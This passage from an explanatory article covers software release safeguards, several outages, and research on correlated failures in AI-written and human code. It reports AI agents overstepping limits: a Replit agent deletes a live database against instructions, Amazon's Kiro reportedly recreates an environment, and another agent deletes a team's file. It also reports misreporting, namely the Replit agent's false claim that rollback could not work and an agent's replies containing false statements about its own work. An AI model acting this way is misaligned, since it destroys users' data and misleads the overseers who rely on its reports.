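The first stage has to last long enough for someone to run into the defect. On any given day, each customer has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of triggering it (1 in 500, spread over 30 days). The chance that at least one of the 10,000 customers in the first stage does so in a day is:

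1 − (1 − 1/15,000)^10,000 ≈ 49%

If the bank widened the release after one day, there would be about an even chance that it had not yet charged any wrong fees. After a month, it would almost certainly have charged some.

A slow rollout usually misses rarer defects. The rarest in Adams's data from IBM would each affect a given user once in 5,000 years. A week with 10,000 customers amounts to about 192 years of use, so the chance of seeing a particular one of these defects is under 4%. Once all million customers have the change, one of them will encounter that defect about every two days.

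Faster coding makes it harder to find which change caused a problem. If the bank releases 20 changes a day and each spends a week in the first stage, 140 changes are in that stage at once. Doubling the output makes it 280, so engineers have twice as many possible causes to check when something goes wrong. They could reduce the number by shortening the stage, but defects would then have less time to appear.

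The programmer could also have put the new rule behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. The bank would install the code with the flag off, turn it on for the first 1%, and turn it off within seconds if customers complained. A flag controls only the code behind it, so it doesn't help if the mistake is in a date function that the whole program uses. Testing also gets harder as a program gains flags, because ten of them allow 1,024 combinations (2^10), and hardly any team tests them all.

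In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading, in one of the most expensive software failures on record. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old trading function. A technician installed the new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the flag started the old function, which sent out a large number of orders. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but the old function then started on those as well.

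### Noticing trouble and undoing it

Monitoring software records measurements such as page load times and the number of failed requests, and alerts an engineer when one leaves its normal range. It is good at detecting crashes and slowness, but not a wrong fee, because the program calculates the fee quickly and reports success.

The bank could monitor the number of fees it charges, but this would work badly in the first stage. Suppose it expects about 300 fees a month from those 10,000 customers. The defect adds 20, but the total typically varies by about 17 through chance, so the increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Among a million customers, the defect would add 2,000 fees to an expected 30,000, while the typical chance variation would be only about 170. Monitoring would clearly reveal the defect only after the rollout had failed to contain it. Complaints are more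 sensitive here, because a customer who paid on the third day knows that the fee is wrong.

Someone also has to act on the warnings. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and the staff did not act on them.

Once the bank knows about the problem, it can roll back the software by reinstalling the previous version. This is quick if the faulty release is the latest one. If the bank has made 50 other changes since, a rollback would remove those too, perhaps including a security fix, and the older version may be unable to read data stored by the newer one. Engineers then have to revert only the faulty change and release the result as a new version. Both methods change only the software, so the bank still has to refund the fees.

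Afterwards the team writes an incident review explaining what happened, why the checks missed the defect and what should change. The bank would add a test for day three, and perhaps a rule that programmers must test both sides of every date limit. Many companies avoid blame in these reviews so that people will admit what they did. Teams also track their change failure rate, which is the share of releases that cause trouble. Some pause new releases once failures have used up an agreed allowance, called an error budget.

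An incident review mostly prevents the same failure from happening again. The Shuttle team made its reviews more useful by searching the rest of the code for similar faults, but few companies have the staff to do that for every incident.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

In November 2026 a defect got past almost all of these safeguards at Microsoft. From 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, could not reach their mailboxes. Other Microsoft 365 services that depend on it also had problems.

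The defect was in the network gateway, the servers that pass users' requests to the services behind them. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a fix that the company began installing on those servers in July. The fix caused a problem with locks, which make tasks take turns using a shared resource. Under certain loads, tasks waiting for a lock used up a server's memory and processing power until it stopped responding.

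Microsoft had run load tests, which send heavy artificial traffic to a server. But it had run them mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem is worse on newer machines with more cores. The mix of test traffic also differed from the traffic that set off the failure. Microsoft rolled out the change in stages over several weeks and found no problems, and the change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

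Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, lists three conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved onto the Exchange gateway, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal and said it would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary report had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed the loss to an unrelated issue from the day before, rather than to planned maintenance.

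About fifteen hours before the outage, a routine automatic switch had moved Teams from one of Microsoft's two gateways to the other. Automatic repairs dealt with the few servers that failed during the day. Monitoring detected a rise in connection problems at 16:03, and at 16:17 the system began sending users to servers that still worked.

That rerouting, which normally keeps the service running when a server fails, spread the failure this time. For example, 8,000 requests might arrive at 100 servers that can each handle 100 at a time.

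| Servers running | Requests for each server |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80 |
| 86 | 93 |
| 79 | 101 |
| 20 | 400 |

In this example, 14 of 100 servers are out for maintenance, and the other 86 can handle the load. If seven more fail, the remaining 79 are overloaded, and each further failure adds to the load on the rest. With all 100 in service, it would have taken 21 failures to overload the rest. At Microsoft, the defect had also lowered the load at which a server would fail. The failures spread across the gateway in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

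Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of separate units so that a problem in one does not spread to the others. It reported that this separation failed because of another issue.

Engineers took about three hours to work out that traffic had not really grown, and that the servers looked overloaded because so many others were missing. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that nearly six hours into the outage, restarting servers and bypassing suspect components had not worked. Restarted servers failed again as soon as they received traffic. In the invented example, twenty restarted servers would each face four times the load they could handle.

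The usual remedies, rollback and feature flags, could not quickly undo the defect behind a Microsoft 365 outage because it was several months old, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president quoted in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. They then took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of a region, and installed the update before letting traffic back in.

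Microsoft might have caught the defect by running its load tests on the same kinds of machine that carried its customers' traffic, which seems the easiest of the missed chances. It could also have had the gateway reject some requests once servers began to overload. In the example, rejecting 100 of the 8,000 requests would have kept the last 79 servers within their limit. It's less clear that this would have worked in the real outage, because the defect depended on the type of traffic as well as the amount.

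One precaution that did work was Microsoft's second gateway, which is built differently from the first. Teams and several other services moved to it, so Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

### Did AI have anything to do with it?

Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes a Microsoft statement of 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". At the time, the company blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, and it published its account of the July fix two days later. The statement is decent evidence that no agent set off the outage, but it is less clear whether Microsoft also meant that no AI had helped write the fix.

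Whether a person or an AI agent wrote the defect would matter for judging AI, but it makes little difference to the safeguards. Tests on the wrong machines would have missed the defect either way, and a rollback would have been just as slow. But if agents make a company's software change faster, more changes will be made on top of a defect that lies dormant for three months, and engineers will find it harder to remove.

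Microsoft's explanation also changed twice in a week, which is a good reason to wait for the final review before drawing lessons from an outage. The planned next steps run into 2027, and some have no date yet, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final report. Microsoft has declared a "Code Red" drive to overhaul how it prevents and handles major failures, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026).

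### Commands that never go through a release

The July fix at least went through testing and a staged rollout. An AI agent can also run commands, and if it has the passwords for a live system, those commands take effect immediately.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to remove fake customers left over from testing. The agent deletes every customer who has never made a payment, including everyone who joined that week. The deletion didn't go through a pull request, so no test ran and no reviewer read the command, and it wasn't tried on 1% of customers first. Engineers can make the same mistake, so careful companies limit who can access live systems.

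Something similar happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

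Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which people could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Lemkin's instruction was only text that the model took into account. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete records, the database would have rejected the command, however the agent interpreted its instructions. The episode also shows why people shouldn't rely on an agent's report of the damage it has done. If Lemkin had believed the report, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

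### Amazon's disputed incidents

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro change a live system. The newspaper's sources said that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

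Amazon called this user error, not AI error. It said the event affected only the service that customers use to examine their AWS spending, and only in one region. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

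Amazon is right that the permissions allowed the deletion. But if the newspaper's account is correct, the agent's judgement also contributed, because an experienced engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted a working environment to make a change. Permissions limit how much damage a bad decision can do. A company can improve both the agent's judgement and its permissions, but it can fix the permissions today, without waiting for a better model.

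The evidence about Amazon's shopping site is more contradictory. After outages there in March 2026, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for an internal engineering meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

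Amazon disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that any such sign-off rule existed.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who follows an agent's bad advice and types the wrong setting has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. A trend is harder to reconcile with a single incident. The note is more credible because it was internal and not meant to reassure the public, but people write such notes before an investigation is complete, and Microsoft's example shows how much early explanations can change. Amazon knows more about the incidents than anyone else, but it also sells AI coding tools. The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI-written code brought down the site, and Amazon's denial is not enough to show that AI had almost no part in them.

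If a sign-off rule did exist, it would also give more work to senior reviewers, who are already short of time.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If a company's agents run 5,000 commands a day on live systems, and one command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, the company will have such a mistake about every 20 days. With a model that makes these mistakes a tenth as often, it will have one about every 200 days, which is still nearly two a year. If the agents' accounts don't have permission to carry out destructive commands, most of these mistakes will only produce error messages.

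The usual rule is to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. An agent investigating wrong fees needs to read payment records but not change them. The permissions should also expire when the task ends, because an agent that keeps every permission it has needed will eventually be able to do almost anything. The company also has to keep passwords for other systems out of the agent's reach, because the agent may find one in a file and use it.

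Permissions can't prevent mistakes in work the agent is supposed to do. An agent whose job is to update the bank's fee settings can update them wrongly. For this kind of work, the company can have the agent write the new settings in a file and open a pull request. The change then goes through tests, review and a staged rollout like any other, instead of taking effect immediately.

A separate test environment is a copy of the system where the agent can experiment without affecting customers. It should hold invented data and have no connection through which a command could reach the live database. As with Microsoft's load tests, its results can be misleading if it differs from the live system. For example, a clean-up command might take a second on 1,000 invented customer records but lock up a database that holds a million real ones.

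Backups limit the damage when a deletion gets through. If the bank copies its database only once a night, it can lose up to a day's transactions, so banks and other busy services usually record changes continuously as well. The account that the agent uses for the data must not have permission to delete the backups. Teams also have to practise restoring backups, since many discover that one is incomplete only when they need it. Another simple precaution is to hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them.

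Nobody can recall a payment that has reached another bank or an email that a customer has read, so a person should approve irreversible actions like these before the agent carries them out. Approval works only if requests are rare. Spending ten seconds on each of the 5,000 daily commands would take about 14 hours, and the reviewer would probably approve everything after the first hour. Twenty requests a day would leave time to read each one properly. Each request should state what the command will affect, for example "this deletes 48,210 customers". Ordinary software should calculate that number, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may also describe the command's effects wrongly.

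In a Gray Swan test, an agent freed up storage by deleting another team's file, which shows how hard it can be to decide which actions need approval. Deleting a temporary file is routine, and the agent may not know that somebody still needs it. Classifying commands by what they could destroy, rather than by what the agent expects them to do, would catch more of these cases but cause more interruptions.

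All these limits slow work down, and delays matter most during an outage. An agent could have been very useful to Microsoft's engineers on 12 November, when they had to diagnose and restart huge numbers of servers, but it would have needed broad powers over live systems when people had the least time to check its work. One compromise is to let an agent take steps that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a few servers, and to have separate software cap how many it can affect in an hour. The same kind of cap would be sensible for older automation. Microsoft's traffic system, which by the company's account was not run by an AI agent, overwhelmed the gateway while working as designed.

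## When do several imperfect checks add up to reliable software?

A defect escapes only if it gets past every check before release. When checks miss defects independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another any more likely, the share that escapes is the product of their miss rates. Suppose automated tests miss 30% of defects, an AI reviewer misses 40% and a human reviewer misses 50%:

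0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Only 6% of the defects escape, although none of the three checks is especially good. By the same rule, a fourth check that missed half would bring this down to 3%, and a fifth like it to 1.5%. In practice the rule usually fails, because the defects that one check misses tend to be hard for the others to catch too, so a team usually can't make software as reliable as it likes by adding mediocre checks.

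### Easy and hard defects

Now suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard. The tests miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, the AI reviewer misses 20% and 60%, and the human reviewer misses 30% and 70%. Each check still misses the same share on average as before. Starting with 100 defects, the checks leave:

| | Easy defects left | Hard defects left | Total left | Share of remaining defects this check missed |
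|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| After tests | 5 | 25 | 30 | 30% |
| After AI review | 1 | 15 | 16 | 53% |
| After human review | 0.3 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 68% |

This time 10.8% of defects escape, nearly twice as many as the product rule predicts. The reviewers are as good as before, but the tests have already removed most of the easy defects, so the reviewers see mostly hard ones. Real reviewers show a similar pattern in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where even the best AI reviewer did worse on bugs that people had missed than on bugs they had caught.

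Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general result for N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the majority answer wins. Take any input, and let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs by randomly chosen programmers:

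chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The second is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which is almost never true. So even programmers who have never met will write programs that fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Voting can help much less than independence predicts when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions with a majority vote fail about 100 times less often than one, whereas independence predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the values of θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, because nobody had measured them. Voting can even make failure more likely on some inputs. If 60% of programmers would get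 a certain input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 65% of the time.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) shows that versions of a program fail together less often when teams deliberately use different methods to write them, because what is hard for one team may be easy for another. In theory, such versions could even fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The same is true of checks. Suppose the human reviewer in the table still misses half of all defects on average, but misses 70% of the easy ones and only 30% of the hard ones. Then 5.2% of defects escape, fewer than the 6% that the product rule gives.

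*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this mathematics to checks on a single program. Its data came from an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs, in which 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests to look for 16 planted faults. The two groups often struggled with different faults. For example, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed another. The researchers used these miss rates to estimate what pairs of checks would miss.

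| Checks applied | Faults left |
|---|---|
| Two code readings | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% |
| One reading and one round of testing | 18.9% |

Reading was the better check by itself, but reading followed by testing left fewer faults than two readings. It also left slightly fewer than the 20.6% expected if the two checks missed faults independently. Sixteen faults are too few to trust the exact percentages, and on one of the two programs the combination did slightly worse than expected under independence. On both programs, though, it left fewer faults than either two readings or two rounds of testing.

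### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers had a strong reason to hope that separately written programs fail independently. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, a majority vote among them would be wrong only about three times in a trillion. However, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) showed that no practical experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

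An experiment was possible at much higher failure rates. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work separately to write the same program, which determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

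The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Such shared failures occurred 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

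Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 180 degrees or zero. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. In an early analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

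Majority voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.0000015 (3 × 0.0007²).

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They thought that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They said their own experiment at UCLA, which used stricter methods, had found very few identical faults.

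In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed together. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and how well voting works depends on these shared failures. The UCLA programmers were also students, and their 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for variety than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had since found that the programs' failures weren't independent either.

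Knight and Leveson seem right about independence, and their critics produced no data against them. The complaint about students is stronger when applied to the failure rate, since Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people had much lower error rates. But nobody showed that professionals' mistakes overlap less, and one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

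The reply also cites an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. Knight and Leveson's explanation was that people who write tests probably overlook the same things as people who write programs. If so, multiplying the miss rate of programmers' own tests by the miss rate of another check is likely to underestimate how many faults get past both.

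Knight and Leveson said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they never said the technique was useless. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

### The same experiment with AI agents

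Writing 27 versions of a program used to be far too expensive for most projects, but AI agents make it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

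| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures with three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

Individually, the agents' programs failed less often than the students', but three agents' programs combined by voting failed more often than three students' programs combined the same way. Voting cut the agents' failures to a third and the students' to about a seventeenth. The comparison is rough because the two experiments generated their inputs differently.

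The agents' programs shared 3.7 times as many failures as expected by chance and the students' about ten times as many, but this comparison understates how correlated the agents' failures were. One program failed 10,469 times. A program that fails so often will coincide with others by luck, and this one accounts for about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs give a clearer picture, since they shared 419 failures when fewer than three were expected by chance.

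Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, so the programs reported that the points didn't fit when they did. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. This mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, although they also found an ambiguity about how to compare angles.

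Mixing agents or languages didn't eliminate shared failures. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems and about 55% of pairs in different languages.

Ron and colleagues seem too generous in calling their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is a useful strategy. Voting mostly protected against the one terrible program and did little about the common mistake. Without that program, the average number of failures would have been 173, not far above the 131 with voting. A team could have done better by choosing the right agent, because the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests never failed.

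This was one small problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Running the agents again would change the exact numbers.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with instructions that asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. For each problem, every model wrote five programs per combination of language and instructions, for a total of 900 programs across all the models. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

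They compared how often two programs failed the same test with the rate expected by chance, given how many tests each program failed. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. Some of this overlap is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, because the calculation treats all tests within each group as equally difficult.

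They then let groups of three or five programs vote. A group counted as correct on a problem only if its majority passed every test. On this measure, average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To judge the gain, Nogueira and colleagues divided it by the gain that independent failures would have given:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) ÷ (reliability expected under independence − average reliability alone)

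A score of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and 0 means it didn't help. The table gives the scores for groups of three.

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Instructions | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most for all twelve. Even with mixed models, voting captured less than half of the possible gain, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, so using a different model helps more than asking the same one to be creative.

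Some mixtures were better than others. Failures overlapped least between programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and groups of three drawn from those two models scored 0.59. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone, while groups drawn from the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Voting is unlikely to help a very good programmer if the other voters are worse and sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

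Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that fail different tests can therefore still share a misunderstanding.

None of the twelve models was among the largest of its time, and contest problems are far smaller and more precisely specified than ordinary software. Encouragingly, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, which matters more for a company that uses one model for everything.

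### One model for the code, the tests and the review

Neither study measured a pipeline in which one model writes, tests and reviews the code, but the results are quite relevant to such a pipeline. As with the misread late-fee rule, a model that made the circle mistake in its program could easily repeat it when working out the expected answers for its tests, which would then pass.

A review by the same AI model has a similar weakness. The review can also be influenced by other checks, a kind of dependence that Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model leaves out. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed may look less carefully, as happened with the bank's late-fee change.

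The checks in such a pipeline are still worth having, because a model can often repair its own mistakes, as GPT-5.5 did in the study by Xiang and colleagues. But multiplying the checks' miss rates as if they were independent is risky, and so is adding more checks of the same kind.

Suppose a model's code has 100 defects, of which 80 are slips and 20 are misreadings of the specification. Its tests miss 30% of the slips and 95% of the misreadings, and its review misses 40% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings. About 27 defects get through both checks, and 17 of them are misreadings. The team can add either another review by the same model or a person who compares the code with the specification. The person misses 60% of the slips but only 30% of the misreadings.

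| Extra check | Share of the original 100 it would miss | Slips left | Misreadings left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6 | 17.1 | 26.7 |
| Second review by the same model | 50% | 3.8 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Person with the specification | 54% | 5.8 | 5.1 | 10.9 |

The person finds slightly fewer defects in general but leaves far fewer behind here, because most of the defects that reach the second review are the kind the person is good at finding. These numbers are invented, and a real second review might do better or worse. But in this example, a team that chose checks by their average detection rate would choose the wrong one.

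### Which checks to combine

The evidence favours adding a different kind of check before repeating one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues proved that if a team has no reason to prefer two rounds of one check to two rounds of another, one round of each will do better. With more than two such checks, spreading effort as evenly as possible works best. The proof doesn't cover checks of very unequal quality, where two rounds of the better check can beat one round of each.

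For AI-written code, the most useful additions are probably checks that don't depend on how the model interpreted the task. A compiler, a proof checker or a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't repeat the model's misreading of a sentence. But these tools can't determine whether the bank should charge a fee on day three, so some expected answers have to come from elsewhere. They could be worked examples that a person wrote into the specification, or results from an older program that customers have relied on for years.

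A team that can use only one model to write the code should choose the strongest. A different model is more useful as a tester or reviewer, but only if it is good at the job, because a weak reviewer can break more programs than it repairs. Writing the same program in another language is hardly worth the effort as a way to avoid shared mistakes.

Cheap agents also make it practical to compare programs' outputs instead of taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. Before release, the bank could have two agents write the late-fee rule, run both versions on random dates and ask a person to settle any differences. If one agent wrote "less than three" and the other "three or less", the outputs would differ on day three.

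Ron and colleagues' results suggest that this could work better than voting. Their failure counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs made the circle mistake. Of the pairs that include at least one of those 18, 78% (540 of 693) also include a program without the mistake, so comparing the two on enough inputs would reveal it. In the other 22%, both programs make the mistake and would agree on the wrong answer, so agreement between two programs is much weaker evidence than it seems.

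Most of these checks still can't catch an error in the specification itself, and keeping people apart so that their mistakes are independent can make such errors more likely. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used separately written software on its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separation would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

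A team can measure how often its checks miss the same defects by planting defects, or going back to bugs that users reported, and recording which checks miss each one. Suppose tests miss 30% of the planted defects and review misses 40%. If the checks missed defects independently, 12% would get past both. If 25% get past both, review is catching only a sixth of the defects that tests miss. Planted defects are mostly slips, so the bugs that users reported are a better guide to shared misunderstandings.

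## How does AI-written code compare with human code in real projects?

Benchmarks and planted defects show what the checks can catch under controlled conditions. In real projects, researchers have to rely on whatever evidence of mistakes is visible when they look. An agent corrects some mistakes before it saves the code, the checks stop others, and the rest appear later as reverts, repairs or code that is hard to change. AI-written code compares badly with human code at some of these stages and well at others.

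### Before the agent saves its work

An agent's log records the mistakes it corrects while working, which people seldom write down. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the logs from a 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote over several weeks, following 678 instructions from a person who wrote none of the code or tests. Leith looked for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something, and the test then passed. Some of these weren't mistakes, because the agent was doing mutation testing, which means breaking code on purpose to see whether the tests catch it. An AI model separated these cases from real errors, and a person checked every error it reported.

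Usable logs survived for 105 occasions on which the agent wrote code, and 15 of those occasions (14.3%) involved an error. In eight cases (7.6%) a new test was wrong, and in three (2.9%) the agent had forgotten to update a test after a correct change. Only four cases (3.8%) involved an error in the program itself. With so few cases, the true rate of program errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 9%.

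The count leaves out every error that the agent's own tests missed, including any caused by misreading a requirement in both the code and the test. It also has no human equivalent. Humphrey's developers counted each error separately, while Leith counted occasions with at least one error, regardless of how much code the agent had written.

Leith also had two AI models check about 3,900 of the agent's statements to its user. About 94% of its simple factual claims were correct. But a reply usually contains several claims, and 22% to 23% of replies had at least one false claim, not counting proposals for fixes. In one case the agent said a missing file was in its separate workspace, when the file had never existed. Someone who supervises an agent by asking it questions, without looking at the code, would be misinformed fairly often.

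### At Google, from first build to production

The most detailed comparison with human code comes from Google, whose editing tools record whether a person or an AI produced each piece of code as it enters a file. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow 3.52 million changes across all languages from April 2025 to April 2026. AI's share of the code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over that year. The quality comparisons below cover only C++, with about 10.5 million lines in the analysis of warnings.

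| Measure | AI-written code relative to human code | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Build failures | about 1.3 times | change |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times | change |
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 times | change |
| All review comments | 1.39 times | change |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times | change |
| Correctness and safety warnings | 0.94 times | line |
| Efficiency warnings | 1.23 times | line |
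| Reverts | about 0.9 times | change |

Sanitizers check a running program for errors such as using memory it has already released. A blocking thread is an objection that the author must resolve before the change can merge. The warnings come from static analysis of the final version of each change.

The last column matters because AI-written changes were longer, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human changes, a ratio of 2.7. If build failures grew in proportion to length, AI-written changes would have had 2.7 times as many as human changes, but they had only 1.3 times as many. AI-written code had slightly fewer correctness warnings per line (0.94 times as many), but that would be about 2.5 times as many per change. These conversions are rough because they use the ratio of median lengths, not total lengths.

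Which count is fairer depends on whether the longer changes accomplish more, which Tran and colleagues did not measure.

The revert rate is less ambiguous, because Google reverted the AI-written changes slightly less often even though they were longer. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that automated checks and reviewers catch the worst errors before or soon after release. Their figures fit that explanation and are about the best evidence available that checks designed for people still work on AI-written code. But Google's checks are unusually thorough, and reviewers raised nearly twice as many blocking objections per AI-written change. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the kind of task, and Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the result.

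AI-written code also used more computing power and memory. Over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people, a difference of about 5%. The difference for memory was about 8%. This seems to be partly because AI wrote out loops about twice as often, where people more often called an optimised library function. AI also more often copied data that it could have moved. No user would report this inefficiency as a failure, and few tests would catch it. Reviewers didn't reliably catch it either, as the researchers found no clear link between the length of a review and whether inefficient code survived it.

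Some of this inefficiency is avoidable. When Tran and colleagues asked a model to rewrite 50 functions and warned it about specific inefficient patterns, the average number of efficiency warnings fell from 1.26 to 1.12 per function. They call the models "highly malleable", but an 11% reduction seems too small to justify that description.

"AI-written" is also a broad category here. It includes both code from agents and short completions that a programmer accepted while typing, and it mixes older models with newer ones, so the study can't show whether agents did better or worse than the average.

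### How often do projects undo AI-written changes?

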